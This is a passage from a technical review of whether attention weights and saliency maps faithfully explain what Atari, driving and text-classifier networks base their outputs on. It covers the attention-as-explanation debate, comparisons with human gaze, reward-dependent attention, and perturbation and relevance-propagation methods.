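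Softmax attention with summed values leaves much less room for attention and influence to differ. After the sum, the next layer has only one set of numbers for all locations, so it cannot undo a change at one of them. We could instead try to offset a change in attention by changing the values. In the three-location example at the start of this report, the fish had a score of 2 and a value of 10. If we raise the score enough to double exp(score) and halve the value to 5, their product stays the same. But the total by which the layer divides rises from 11.11 to 18.50, so the output falls from 7.14 to 4.29. In Mott and colleagues' agent, part of each value is a fixed code for the location's position, which training cannot shrink.

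Even in that agent, someone setting the weights by hand could change them without changing the answer. Each answer contains 184 numbers and depends on 540 weights. To keep the answer the same and the weights summing to one, the changes must satisfy 185 equations in 540 unknowns, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to shift the weights. The agent itself cannot use most of them, because it sets all 540 weights through a single query of 72 numbers, and a different query would usually produce a different answer. A central issue in the debate over language models became whether to consider any map that a person could impose or only those that the network could produce.

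### Adding up heads and layers

An attention layer with several queries has several heads, each with its own map. A figure that averages these maps can mislead even if each one is accurate. Suppose one head has weights of 0.9 on the fish and 0.1 on the bar, and another has 0.2 on the fish and 0.8 on the bar. The average is 0.55 for the fish and 0.45 for the bar, so the averaged map is brighter over the fish. But if the later layers do not use the first head's output when choosing the action, the agent relied mainly on the bar. Mott and colleagues avoid this by drawing their four maps separately.

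Attention weights are also harder to interpret when attention layers are stacked. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models and many robot policies, has many attention layers, and each one after the first attends to the output of the layer below rather than the input. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how far such networks can be trusted, describes the weights as increasingly diffuse in the deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace an output back to particular parts of the input.

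A common repair is attention rollout, which multiplies the layers together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula

rollout = Πₗ (Aₗ + I)/2

where Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and I stands for the copy of its own contents that each location carries forward. Suppose that in the lower layer location B gives a weight of 0.8 to location A and 0.2 to itself, and that the upper layer then attends only to B. A map of the upper layer is bright over B alone. Rollout treats half of B's contents as copied and half as attended, so it credits A with 0.4 and B with 0.6.

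Rollout corrects for some of the mixing, but it still leaves out the value vectors and the output. According to Mondal and Jagtap, in image classifiers it can highlight both dogs in a picture when the prediction concerns only one of them. For an agent, it would produce the same map for moving up as for firing.

### The debate over language models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with high attention weights were responsible for a network's output. They trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions before the attention layer, so the numbers stored for each word can reflect every other word.

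They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the words in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for IMDb film reviews and was around 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. The other two measures generally correlated considerably more strongly with each other than either did with attention.

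Next they shuffled the trained networks' attention weights for each text at random 100 times. In many cases the output hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the attention. Then they searched for adversarial attention weights, which were as different from the originals as possible but changed the classification probabilities by no more than 0.01. They often found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial map highlighted "was", yet the network gave the review the same 0.01 probability of being positive. They argue that the two words cannot both be the one responsible for that output.

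The one clear exception was that changing the attention weights did change the prediction when the network had predicted diabetes from a hospital record. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are enough on their own to indicate diabetes.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer itself, which is an easier test than whether they identify the important words. They set selected weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to one again, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

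Removing a single item gave results mildly favourable to attention. The item with the highest weight usually had more effect than one chosen at random, and when it had less, the two weights were usually close. But on each of four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of the test documents. These networks assigned attention weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, so the effect is surprisingly weak.

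Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. Removing items in order of their gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals. For every network that mixed information before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this result in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, writing that removing low-attention words sometimes caused catastrophic failures, but that claim is stronger than the single-removal results support.

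Both teams found that much of the mismatch between attention and influence came from mixing. Jain and Wallace also trained networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. In these networks, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the film reviews, and from around 0.1 to about 0.65 on the newsgroup posts. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent networks, convolutional networks that combine each word only with its neighbours, and networks with no mixing. The less a network mixed, the fewer items they had to remove before the decision changed, and without mixing the attention weights did about as well as gradients. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found that an ordinary LSTM again needed many removals before its decision changed, while two modified LSTMs, designed to keep the stored representations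 of the words distinct, needed far fewer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. A network's attention component computes its weights from the text and is trained together with the layers that use them. Jain and Wallace instead chose the weights separately for each text, without using that component. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number, and their success is unsurprising. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false, since attention might provide one of several explanations.

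To support this, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention weights at the same value for every word and retrained the networks. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on the IMDb reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. If a network can do without attention, the small effect of shuffling the weights reveals little about attention in general. They also trained eight copies of the same network from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, attention already varied widely between the copies, which made the adversarial maps there look less remarkable.

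A fairer adversary, in their view, would be a complete network with its own trained attention component. They trained such networks to match the original's predictions while keeping their attention far from the original's:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes the attention apart. These networks did exist. They predicted about as accurately as the originals with substantially different attention, although the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace had obtained by treating each text separately.

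Finally, they tested whether the different sets of weights were equally useful. They trained a small network that looks at each word without its context, and imposed fixed attention weights on it. The F1 scores were:

| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
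| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the ones the small network learned itself, and the adversarial weights mostly did harm, though on the anaemia records the adversary had not moved as far from the original. So the original weights were not arbitrary. The table shows that they fall on words that are informative about the task, but not whether the original network's prediction depended on those words. The trained adversaries suggest caution about that, as Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say. They think the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

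Later reviews tend to agree with the critics on faithfulness but still see uses for attention maps. Mondal and Jagtap think that the adversarial results fundamentally undermine raw attention maps as causal explanations, but note that engineers still use them for debugging. Kadem and Zheng recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by switching off individual heads. They cite 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT this way and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the ones that mattered. Such tests can also miss important heads, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect and both look unimportant.

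*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls the distinction between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an active research question. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), most of the early evidence came from classifiers. Its own experiments use models that generate text, and they confirm that the intervention has moved attention, by 16% to 24%, before looking for the predicted change in behaviour. The earlier debate lacked this check, without which unchanged behaviour might only mean that the intervention had failed to move attention.

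### What carries over to agents

The findings on mixing carry over most directly. In the text experiments, attention weights matched influence better when the network had mixed its inputs less beforehand, and that result doesn't seem specific to text. If it holds for images, the maps from Sparse FLS, which mixes only within a patch, should be more reliable in this respect than maps from a convolutional LSTM. The warning about large values applies to any layer that takes a weighted average.

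The adversarial results carry over less well. A classifier that sorts reviews into good and bad has one output number, while the Seaquest agent has 18 action probabilities and a value estimate. The agent also acts repeatedly, so its errors can accumulate in a way that a text classifier's don't. An alternative map that shifted the action probabilities by Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01 in every frame would change about ten actions in a thousand, and any of those might lose the submarine.

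Reviews also contain many words that support the same classification, so a classifier can lose one and still give the same answer. A game screen often has only one object that shows a given piece of information, such as the oxygen bar. The bar is like the few telling words in the diabetes records, where attention did match influence on the prediction. However, an agent with a memory may have a substitute for the bar, such as a count of the steps since it last surfaced.

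Nikulin and colleagues' comparison of Sparse FLS with the standard network closely resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights, because the standard network in effect has the same weight everywhere. It played about as well as Sparse FLS on most of the games. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning implies that those games are poor tests of whether attention can explain an agent's actions, since the agent does not need attention to play them. A trained Sparse FLS agent may still use its gate, however, because a network can come to rely on a component that it could have done without.

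The text experiments don't test the routes around the map, because their classifiers read one document and produce one answer, with no previous action, reward or memory of earlier documents. Neither Mott and colleagues nor Nikulin and colleagues trained the fairer kind of adversary, a second agent that plays like the first but attends elsewhere, so their papers leave open how many different maps could accompany the same play.

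## What does it show when attention follows human gaze or rising danger?

Researchers can compare an agent's attention with another measurement, such as where people look when they play the same game, or how close a simulated car is to a collision. If the two correlate over thousands of frames, the evidence doesn't rest on a few lucky examples. But these comparisons show only correlation, and in most of them researchers don't change the frame to see whether the agent acts differently.

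### Recording where players look

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of four amateur players over 117 hours and 20 Atari games. The games normally run at 60 frames a second, and people need about a quarter of a second to react, so an ordinary recording would pair each action with a later frame than the one the player reacted to. To avoid this, the experimenters paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. The pauses also gave players time to look at several things before acting. In one crowded frame of the game Frostbite, a player took 1,158 milliseconds and made several eye movements before acting.

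The recordings support the idea that people's gaze reveals something about their decisions. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues trained networks to copy the players' actions. When the networks also received a prediction of where the player would look, they copied those actions 7% more accurately on average, and the networks' game scores rose by an average of 115%.

A common measure of how well a heatmap matches gaze is normalized scanpath saliency, or NSS. It first rescales the map so that its brightness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled brightness over the places where the player looked:

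NSS = Σᵢ fᵢ (sᵢ − mean) / SD ÷ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here sᵢ is the map's brightness at pixel i and fᵢ is the number of times the player's gaze rested there. Suppose a map has five equal patches, four with a brightness of 1 and one with a brightness of 6. The mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the normalized brightness is −0.5 for the dim patches and 2 for the bright one. If the player looks at the bright patch three times and at a dim patch once, the NSS is (2 + 2 + 2 − 0.5)/4, or about 1.4. A map unrelated to gaze would score about 0, and a map that is bright where the player does not look would score below 0.

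### How well attention maps match gaze

Nikulin and colleagues ran trained agents on an early release of these recordings and calculated the NSS of the agents' attention maps. They tested their own designs as well as DAQN, which is Sorokin and colleagues' DARQN without the memory, and RS-PPO, which is Yang and colleagues' design with a different training algorithm. The last column below, from Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, gives the score of optical flow, a calculation of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame.

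| Game | DAQN | RS-PPO | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, summed | Dense FLS | Optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.34 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.24 |
| Enduro | 0.59 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.14 | 1.02 |
| Seaquest | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.73 |
| Space Invaders | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.57 | −0.23 | 0.85 |

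No agent does best overall. Four designs come first on at least one game, and Dense FLS, which narrowly leads on Breakout, comes last on Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. Nikulin and colleagues write that all the models do better than random, but those two Dense FLS scores are below zero. The two scores vary a lot between training runs, so they may not be reliably worse than chance, but they are not evidence of a match.

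The paper's introduction calls the match with human attention close, which is hard to reconcile with the table. A network that Zhang, Walshe and colleagues trained to predict gaze scored between 4.67 and 8.42 on these five games. Optical flow, which is computed without a policy or any information about rewards, scored higher than every agent on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. The comparison is rough because Nikulin and colleagues shrank the images and combined the gaze from eight successive frames, and the coarse patches of Sparse FLS could hardly follow small eye movements. Still, a calculation that chooses no actions can evidently match gaze at least as well as these attention maps do.

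A map also gets a higher NSS for highlighting places where players often look, whatever is happening at the time. Nikulin and colleagues also used shuffled AUC, which corrects for this. It is the probability that a place where the player looked in this frame is brighter on the map than a place where players looked in other frames, so chance is 0.5. On Seaquest, Sparse FLS scored 0.453, below chance, although its NSS was above zero. Its map probably highlighted the places where players often look and was little help in predicting where the player was looking at that moment. Dense FLS had the highest shuffled AUC on Seaquest, 0.693, but played the game much worse than Sparse FLS.

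### Do agents look more human as they improve?

Nikulin and colleagues used frames from games played by people, but skilled players reach situations an agent may never have met. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used frames from the agents' own games. Nobody had recorded eye movements for those frames, so they trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look.

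Their agents had no attention layer. Guo and colleagues made saliency maps by perturbation, blurring the image around one pixel at a time and recording how much the blur changed the numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities:

saliency of a pixel = ½ ‖output for the original image − output for the blurred image‖²

Any similarity between these maps and human gaze is therefore not direct evidence about attention layers.

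Over six games, the average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it. More than half of the final correlation was therefore already present in networks with random weights, which respond to edges and contrasts that people also notice. The maps of five agents trained from different random starting points were much more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.924. These agents had learned to respond to much the same things, often not what a person would look at. The predicted gaze correlated at only 0.562 with real gaze, so prediction errors may account for some of the difference between the agents and people.

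Guo and colleagues found that an agent's attention maps became more similar to human gaze as its score rose, with an average correlation of 0.813 during training. However, many things change steadily during training, and any two that rise together will correlate. They partly addressed this by also comparing the maps with motion and simple visual contrast, which were less closely related to score (0.404 and −0.258, respectively). They also compared finished agents from several other training algorithms and found a correlation of 0.631 between score and similarity to gaze. This is better evidence of a link because it does not come from following one agent over time. It concerns the average quality of play, though, so it does not show why an agent took a particular action.

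Attention that matches human gaze does not always go with good play. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps matched predicted gaze better in the frames just before an agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one such frame, the Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost much as a person would, then ran into it. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of good perception followed by a bad decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the match got worse before a death, which they take as a failure to notice what mattered. Both readings are reasonable but are still hypotheses, and Guo and colleagues recommend testing such ideas by changing the state of the game.

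### Why a match with gaze is not enough

A match with human gaze is evidence that an attention map is plausible, since the map is bright where a competent person would look. To conclude that the map is also faithful, we would have to assume that the agent needs the same information as the person and gets it from the same places. A moving enemy, for example, may attract a person's eye and receive a high attention weight because it is conspicuous, while the later layers use other information to select the action.

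A faithful map can also match human gaze poorly. Nikulin and colleagues show a Sparse FLS agent that ignores targets in the upper part of the Seaquest screen. If the agent really does not use those targets, a faithful map should not highlight them, and it will match gaze less well whenever players look there. Changing the map to agree with the players would hide a fault in the agent.

The oxygen bar is an even clearer example. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of a reward now, and at γ = 0.99 it counts for about 61%. The Seaquest agent with γ = 0.9 concentrated on an approaching enemy, as the human gaze model did. With γ = 0.99 it also responded to the oxygen bar. People seldom look at the bar because they can remember roughly how full it is, so responding to it lowered the agent's match with human gaze, even though the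 bar matters in the game. The agent with γ = 0.9 also scored 15% higher.

Guo and colleagues assume that whatever a person looks at matters, but that the person may also keep track of other important things without looking at them. They therefore used a second measure, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, that mainly penalises an agent for missing what the person looked at. This makes the comparison fairer to the agent, but it still judges the agent by what the person needed to look at.

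A test of whether an attention map is faithful must use the agent's own behavior. If the map and the gaze model highlight different regions of a frame, a researcher can change each region separately and see which change alters the agent's action. Frames where they highlight the same region are less useful, because a map that merely resembles gaze would look the same there as one that reflects the agent's decision.

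### Attention and the risk of a collision

A driving agent's attention can be compared with danger instead of human gaze. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied three agents that drive in simulations of real traffic recorded by Waymo. Each agent receives its surroundings as 280 tokens, which are lists of numbers, instead of an image. Of these, 5 describe its own car, 40 describe the eight nearest road users at five successive moments, 200 describe points on the road, 25 describe traffic lights and 10 describe the planned route. An attention layer with 16 learned queries combines the tokens using softmax weights, and further layers process the result.

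For each tenth of a second, Benabdelouahad and colleagues estimated the time to collision, or TTC, which is how long it would take the car to hit another road user if both kept their current speeds. They turned it into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 − TTC / 3 seconds, with anything below 0 set to 0

A collision 1.5 seconds away gives a risk of 0.5. The researchers then tested whether the share of attention on other road users rose and fell with the risk.

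The answer depends on how one combines the drives. Suppose that on a busy street the risk goes from 0.6 to 0.8 while attention to other road users goes from 2% to 3%, and that on a quiet road the risk goes from 0.1 to 0.3 while attention goes from 5% to 6%. Attention rises with risk on both drives. If we put all the moments together, however, high risk seems to go with low attention, because the busy street has more of one and less of the other. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore calculated a rank correlation ρ for each drive separately. They averaged these after a standard transformation that keeps correlations near 1 from distorting the mean:

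average ρ = tanh( mean of arctanh ρᵢ )

For the agent with the most detailed reward, the average was 0.291 (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442). Pooling all the moments from all the drives gave 0.088. The researchers attribute the difference to pooling, but the two figures also cover different drives. The pooled figure includes all 50 scenarios, while the average leaves out 19 in which the risk hardly changed. Leaving those out makes sense because attention cannot follow a risk that stays the same, but it means that 0.291 describes only the drives where the risk varied.

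More road users might be nearby when the risk is high, which could automatically raise their share of attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues controlled for the number of road users, and the correlation fell only from 0.262 to 0.247. They did not rule out that the layer gives more weight to whatever is close or approaching fast. The risk score is computed from distance and closing speed, so such a layer's attention would follow risk even if it had no effect on the car's steering and braking.

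Some of the more striking figures come from scenarios chosen because they showed the effect. In 16 scenarios with a correlation above 0.3, the average correlation was 0.522, but selecting for high correlations guarantees a high average. In the same scenarios, attention to other road users rose by 77% between low and high risk, from 3.9% to 6.8% of the total. Other road users account for 14% of the tokens, so even at high risk they received less than half of the attention they would get if the layer spread it evenly. This doesn't prove that the agent neglected them, because a small weight can multiply a large value, but it fits poorly with the description of the agent as watchful.

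An agent can pay attention to danger without responding well to it. In the scenario that Benabdelouahad and colleagues discuss in most detail, the correlation between risk and attention to other road users was 0.990 for the agent with the simplest reward and 0.769 for the agent with the most detailed reward. Yet the first agent's drive ended early, after 39 of the 80 steps, and it crashed in two of the three scenarios tested.

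### Three rewards and three patterns of attention

The main purpose of the driving study was to find out whether the reward shapes attention. The three agents had the same architecture and training data but different rewards:

basic = −(collision) − (leaving the road) − (running a red light)

minimal = basic − 0.2 (leaving the route) + 0.2 (making progress)

complete = minimal + 0.2 (comfort) − 0.1 (speeding) − 0.2 max(0, 1 − TTC / 1.5 seconds)

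Each term in brackets is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. The last term of the complete reward is a penalty that grows as a collision gets closer, starting at 1.5 seconds. All three agents drove about equally well on the full test set, with accuracies between 96.7% and 97.4%, but they distributed their attention differently:

| Part of the input | Share of tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
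| Planned route | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road geometry | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | 14.3% | – | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The agent that was not rewarded for following the route gave it the least attention, as one would expect if training directs attention towards useful information. However, its 7.1% figure comes from only 3 scenarios, compared with 50 for each of the other agents. Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe route attention as following the amount of navigation reward, but this does not explain why it halves between the minimal and complete agents, whose navigation rewards are identical. The complete reward adds other objectives, and because softmax weights sum to 1, more attention to information relevant to them leaves less for the route.

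Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report a "vigilance prior", meaning that the complete agent attends more to other road users even when nothing is close. This was true in 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, and in those 16 the complete agent's attention was 151% higher on average. In the other 10, the difference was absent or reversed. Over all 50 scenarios, the difference was between 5.6% and 4.2%. The agents also drive differently and so end up in different situations. They also report a gap at the first step, which is more informative because both agents start from the same recorded second of traffic.

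The study cannot show which part of the complete reward was responsible, because that reward adds the comfort terms, speed terms and collision penalty all at once. The attention results also come from only one trained network per reward, though all three agents started from the same random seed. Training several agents per reward would show how much of the difference between the columns is due to chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results with text classifiers suggest that it could be considerable.

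The attention figures are also averages over all heads and queries in a single layer, so they could hide a single query that the later layers mainly rely on.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues write that they "sidestep the faithfulness debate entirely" and claim only that rewards shape attention. Although they tested only one agent per reward, their result is evidence that attention depends on more than the architecture and the scene, because the same kind of network distributed its attention differently over the same kind of traffic when the reward changed. Engineers can also use attention to look for errors. If an agent is rewarded for following a route but its attention to the route stays near zero, there may be a mistake in the reward or the input. High attention would show that the agent can access the route information, but not whether its actions depend on it. Engineers could test that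 directly by moving the route waypoints and watching whether the car turns.

### Following attention through training

Beylier and colleagues combined measurements over training with tests of behaviour. Their agents have no attention weights, and the "attention" they measured comes from relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output. They added up the relevance of the pixels in each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks in Breakout, and averaged over 50 frames. They used the same frames throughout training, so any change in an object's share must come from the network.

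An object's share of relevance depends partly on its appearance. In a version of Pong with an enlarged ball, the ball's share was larger before the agent had learned anything. It is therefore safer to compare the same object's share between agents or over time than to conclude from a larger share that the bricks are more important to an agent than the ball.

In Breakout, relevance first moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle under all four training algorithms, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to forecast the return from each action, had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the score alone would not have revealed this difference.

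Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost their entire score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little relevance for any of the agents, had no measurable effect. The profiles had therefore reflected a real dependence on how the bricks looked. But this does not show that DQN aimed at particular bricks or had any strategy involving them, because the new colour may simply have disturbed a network trained only on the original colours.

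They also traced part of the difference to the training procedure. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of relevance rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with the new colours, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Each setting had only three agents.

A second experiment used two versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball earned points, and in the other both did. An earlier paper on the same games, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, had introduced a test in which both balls reach the agent's side at once, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Across 100 such trials per agent, agents tended to go for the ball that had more relevance. Agents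 trained with a second ball that earned no points still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it. The score would not have shown that they hadn't learned to ignore it.

The 2024 paper also counted how often a single unit in the network responded to several objects together, such as the ball and the agent's own paddle. This partly addresses a limitation of ordinary heatmaps, which cannot show whether objects mattered in combination. In all versions of the game, relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late in training, at about the time the score rose.

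The third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm learned to press the button whose colour matched a display. Agents relied mostly on sensing the arm's position and movement, which is enough when the buttons never move. When Beylier and colleagues moved the buttons around during training, a new group of agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance. This fits the idea that the first group had memorised where the buttons were. But the second group had hardly mastered the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with the first group's 76.4, so the groups also differed greatly in skill. Repeating the comparison with gradient maps gave a difference in the same direction, but the result was statistically inconclusive.

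Beylier and colleagues state that profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the features it attends to, so they added behavioural tests. The driving study includes no such tests. Researchers could track attention weights through training in the same way, on the same frames and with several agents per condition, but they would still need the recoloured bricks and the choice between two balls to show that the weights affected the action.

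## How can one measure what an action depended on?

Beylier and colleagues found out what their Breakout agents relied on by repainting the bricks and watching the scores. Perturbation maps automate this idea by altering one part of a frame after another and measuring how the agent's output changes. Researchers can therefore use them to check an attention map, though the choice of what to alter and which output to record can determine the result.

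### Blurring one spot at a time

The blurring method that Guo and colleagues compared with human gaze comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. For each spot, they blend the frame with a blurred copy of itself. The blurred copy counts most at the spot and fades to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. They compare the network's outputs for the two frames using two scores, the first of which is the formula behind Guo and colleagues' maps, written out action by action:

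policy score = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

value score = ½ (V − V′)²

Here zₐ is the network's raw output for action a, before the softmax turns outputs into probabilities, and V is the value estimate. The prime marks results for the altered frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this every five pixels and draw the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

Suppose a Seaquest agent has only three actions, moving up, firing and moving left, with raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0. After the softmax, the probability of moving up is 0.665. If blurring the oxygen bar lowers the output for moving up from 2 to 1 and doesn't change the others, that probability falls to 0.422. The bar's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs, or ½ × 1² = 0.5. Now suppose blurring a fish raises all three outputs by 1, because the screen looks safer without it. The fish's score is ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5,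 so the map is three times as bright over the fish as over the bar. Yet blurring the fish doesn't change any action's probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

A dark patch on a blur map is also hard to interpret. Blurring removes fine detail but largely preserves broad areas of colour, so a blurred oxygen bar may still be readable. The agent may also remember what it saw before the blur. In Pong, an agent trained by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot it could not return. While the agent prepared this shot, the blur map was bright over its own paddle and dark over the ball. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves, since the ball and the opponent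 behave predictably. They may be right, but they blurred the ball only in the current frame, and the agent had a recurrent memory, so it could have been tracking the ball from earlier, sharp frames.

### Whole objects and single actions

People think of a game in terms of objects, so Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, alter one object at a time. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then paints over it in the background colour. The object's score is

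Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where a is the action that the agent chose. A positive score marks a "good" object, one whose presence raises the forecast return, and a negative score marks a "bad" one.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that both methods highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. They give a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen takes no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of White's position, so both methods mark it as important. The blur method also marks a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the value of the move Stockfish played.

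Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax. It then measures how far the chosen action's share falls when something changes, which they call Δp. It also compares the remaining actions with one another before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if their relative values stay the same. The two parts combine as follows:

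K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if the change hurts the chosen action in particular and does not reshuffle the others.

The next table applies all three formulas to the Seaquest example. For brevity, the example uses the same numbers as raw outputs and as Q-values, and every method spoils an object in the same way. The last row adds an enemy to the left of the submarine. When that enemy is removed, going left scores as high as going up.

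| Object spoiled | Outputs for up, fire, left | Probability of up | Blur score | Object score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | – | – | – |
| Oxygen bar | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Fish | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Enemy on the left | 2, 1, 2 | 0.422 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The blur formula ranks the enemy first, the object formula ranks it last, and SARFA ranks it just behind the oxygen bar. All three use the same outputs, and none contains a mistake. The rankings differ because the blur score measures any change in the outputs, the object score measures the change in the forecast for the chosen action, and SARFA measures the change in how that action compares with the others.

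SARFA lowers an object's score if removing it changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, which is open to question. The enemy and the bar have the same effect on the probability of up, but the enemy scores slightly lower because its removal helps only one of the alternatives. Yet the enemy fully explains why the submarine went up instead of left.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with blur maps and 25% with object maps. SARFA evidently helped people find good moves, but as with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks, helping people does not make a map faithful. A map of the pieces that a chess teacher would point to might have helped just as much, regardless of what Stockfish had computed.

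### Working backwards from the output

Relevance propagation, the method behind Beylier and colleagues' profiles, works backward from the network's output without changing the image. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units below according to how much each contributed, keeping the total relevance the same. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and received 6 from the oxygen bar's features, 3 from the fish's and 1 from the water's, the simplest rule passes back 6, 3 and 1.

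These shares do not measure how much the output would change if the bar vanished. Removing the bar's contribution may switch other units on or off, so the output could fall by much more than 6 or hardly at all.

The rules for dividing relevance also vary. Leon Sixt and colleagues report in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that many variants do not explain a network's decisions faithfully. As relevance passes down through the layers, the map can converge on the same pattern whichever output it started from. For a Seaquest agent, the map for moving up would then look much like the map for firing.

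Beylier and colleagues chose relevance propagation partly because it put most of its relevance on the objects in their Pong games, while gradient and perturbation maps put more than 60% on the background. This makes the method plausible but doesn't show that it is accurate, since an agent might depend on something in the background. The experiment with recoloured bricks is better evidence for the method because it tested the agents' behaviour.

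### Deleting and restoring pixels

A deletion test checks whether a saliency map is faithful to the network. The experimenter deletes pixels from the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and records how quickly the network's output falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall fastest when pixels are deleted in this order. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a completely degraded image and restoring the brightest pixels first.

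Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used insertion because deletion is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. They trained DQN agents on four games, obscured the images once with black pixels and once with random ones, and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. They recorded both the Q-value, which depends heavily on how good the situation is overall, and the advantage, which is how much the value of the chosen action exceeds the overall value of the situation. The table gives the average area under the insertion curve for Pac-Man, where higher is better.

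| Output and filling | Black square moved over the image | Blur | SARFA | Pixels in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
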